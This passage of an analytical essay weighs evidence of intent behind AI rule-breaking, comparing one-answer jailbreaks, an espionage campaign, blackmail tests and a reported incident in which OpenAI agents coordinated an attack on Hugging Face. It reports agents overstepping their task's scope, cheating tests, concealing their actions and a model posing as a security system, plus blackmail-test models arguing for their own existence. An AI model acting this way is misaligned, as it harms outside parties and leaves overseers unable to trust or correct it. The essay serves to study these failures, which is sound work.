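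The evaluation gave the agents a reason to seek a high score but didn't instruct them to attack another company. However, the task wasn't entirely ordinary. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους και «επιτέθηκαν»*, a Greek news report on the investigation, METR found that the agents who began communicating had received an impossible task by mistake. This resembles the blackmail scenario, where the models had no legitimate way to succeed, except that nobody at OpenAI had planned for the task to be impossible.

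OpenAI also found agents cheating in tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one with a protein database and one with a spreadsheet. A general tendency to get a high score by any means would explain this better than an interest in hacking. Reinforcement learning could produce such a tendency if it rewarded answers that fooled the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

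According to Newsbeast, many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, and nearly all of them joined in anyway. Their statements are closer to recognizing a prohibition than anything the activation studies found, because they concern what the agents were allowed to do and not just whether the topic was dangerous. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport cautions that the agents' reasoning is text that a language model produced in response to a program's prompts. That is true of every reasoning trace, and it doesn't settle whether the text influenced what the agents did next.

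Another reason for caution is that METR's three-person team had too many records to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to analyze them. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

### Which observations favour intent?

An observation is evidence of intent if we would be less likely to see it in a model that had no aim. An aim should persist when the prompt is reworded, but a habit can persist too.

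Steps that the prompt didn't supply can also be evidence, depending on where the model got them. Any answer to a request for instructions contains steps that the user didn't know, and the model may be repeating a procedure from its training text. The evidence is stronger if the steps suit an unfamiliar situation or if the model adapts to obstacles, especially if it reaches the same result by different routes when the obstacles differ.

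Concealment comes closest to showing that a model is aware of a rule, because there is usually no reason to hide something unless somebody would object. In one blackmail run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed Kyle's wife, posing as an automated security system, instead of threatening him. The model might still have been imitating stories about wrongdoing, in which people often hide what they did. Concealment would be better evidence if the model hid its actions only from people who could stop it.

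| Observation | One-answer jailbreak | Espionage campaign | Blackmail tests | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists when wording or setting changes | Often not | Unknown | Yes, across several versions | Cheating also occurred in unrelated tests |
| Takes steps nobody supplied | Few, apart from the answer's content | Many, within assigned tasks | The threat itself | The attack and the cooperation |
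| Adapts to obstacles | Little opportunity | Yes, with the framework's help | Limited opportunity | Yes, after an impossible task |
| Conceals what it is doing | No reason to hide it from the user | None reported | In at least one run | In many cases |

A typical one-answer jailbreak offers little evidence about whether the model had an aim, partly because it is so short. The model meets no obstacle to work around, and it has no reason to hide the forbidden answer from the only person present, who wants it. The absence of workarounds and concealment therefore isn't good evidence that the model had no aim.

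A jailbroken agent on a long task has more opportunities to show that it is pursuing a goal. In the espionage campaign, Claude chose methods, tested them and used the results in its next steps, which is decent evidence that it was pursuing the tasks it had received. But it isn't evidence that Claude intended to break a rule, because an agent might try a second way into a system after the first one fails even if it believes the owner has agreed.

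Researchers could separate the two by having a jailbroken agent discover halfway through that the owner never agreed. If it stopped, it had probably helped because of the false story. If it continued and began hiding its work, that would be much stronger evidence that it was knowingly breaking the rule.

### Conclusions that don't carry over

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same month the model was one of those that broke into Hugging Face. The comparison is rough, because FAR.AI tested the commercial product with OpenAI's filters around it. Still, a model that resists malicious users may break rules when no malicious user is present. Conversely, Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak, but that is little evidence of whether it would attack another company on its own.

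Defences against jailbreaks may not work against unprompted rule-breaking either. A filter that looks for malicious requests won't catch an agent that receives a harmless request and breaks the rules later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts failures with no outside attacker in a separate category, the "agentic insider threat", because lists of attack types tend to misclassify them. The survey's claim that no test before release can detect such a threat is true only because its definition is limited to agents that behave well in tests. Agents can also break rules during tests, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

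*Good Models, Bad Choices* described it as reassuring that nobody had seen such dramatic misbehaviour outside experiments, and suggested that safety training keeps it in check. The Hugging Face incident makes that harder to believe about rule-breaking in general. But it doesn't confirm the blackmail results, because the models behaved differently. In the blackmail tests, models wrote about protecting their own existence. Some of the agents in July did almost the opposite, accepting their own failure in order to help the group.

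The incident isn't evidence that jailbroken chatbots know they are breaking rules, either. Many of the July agents wrote that the attack was outside their test, and many tried to hide what they were doing. A chatbot that explains a poison to someone posing as a toxicologist may have done neither.
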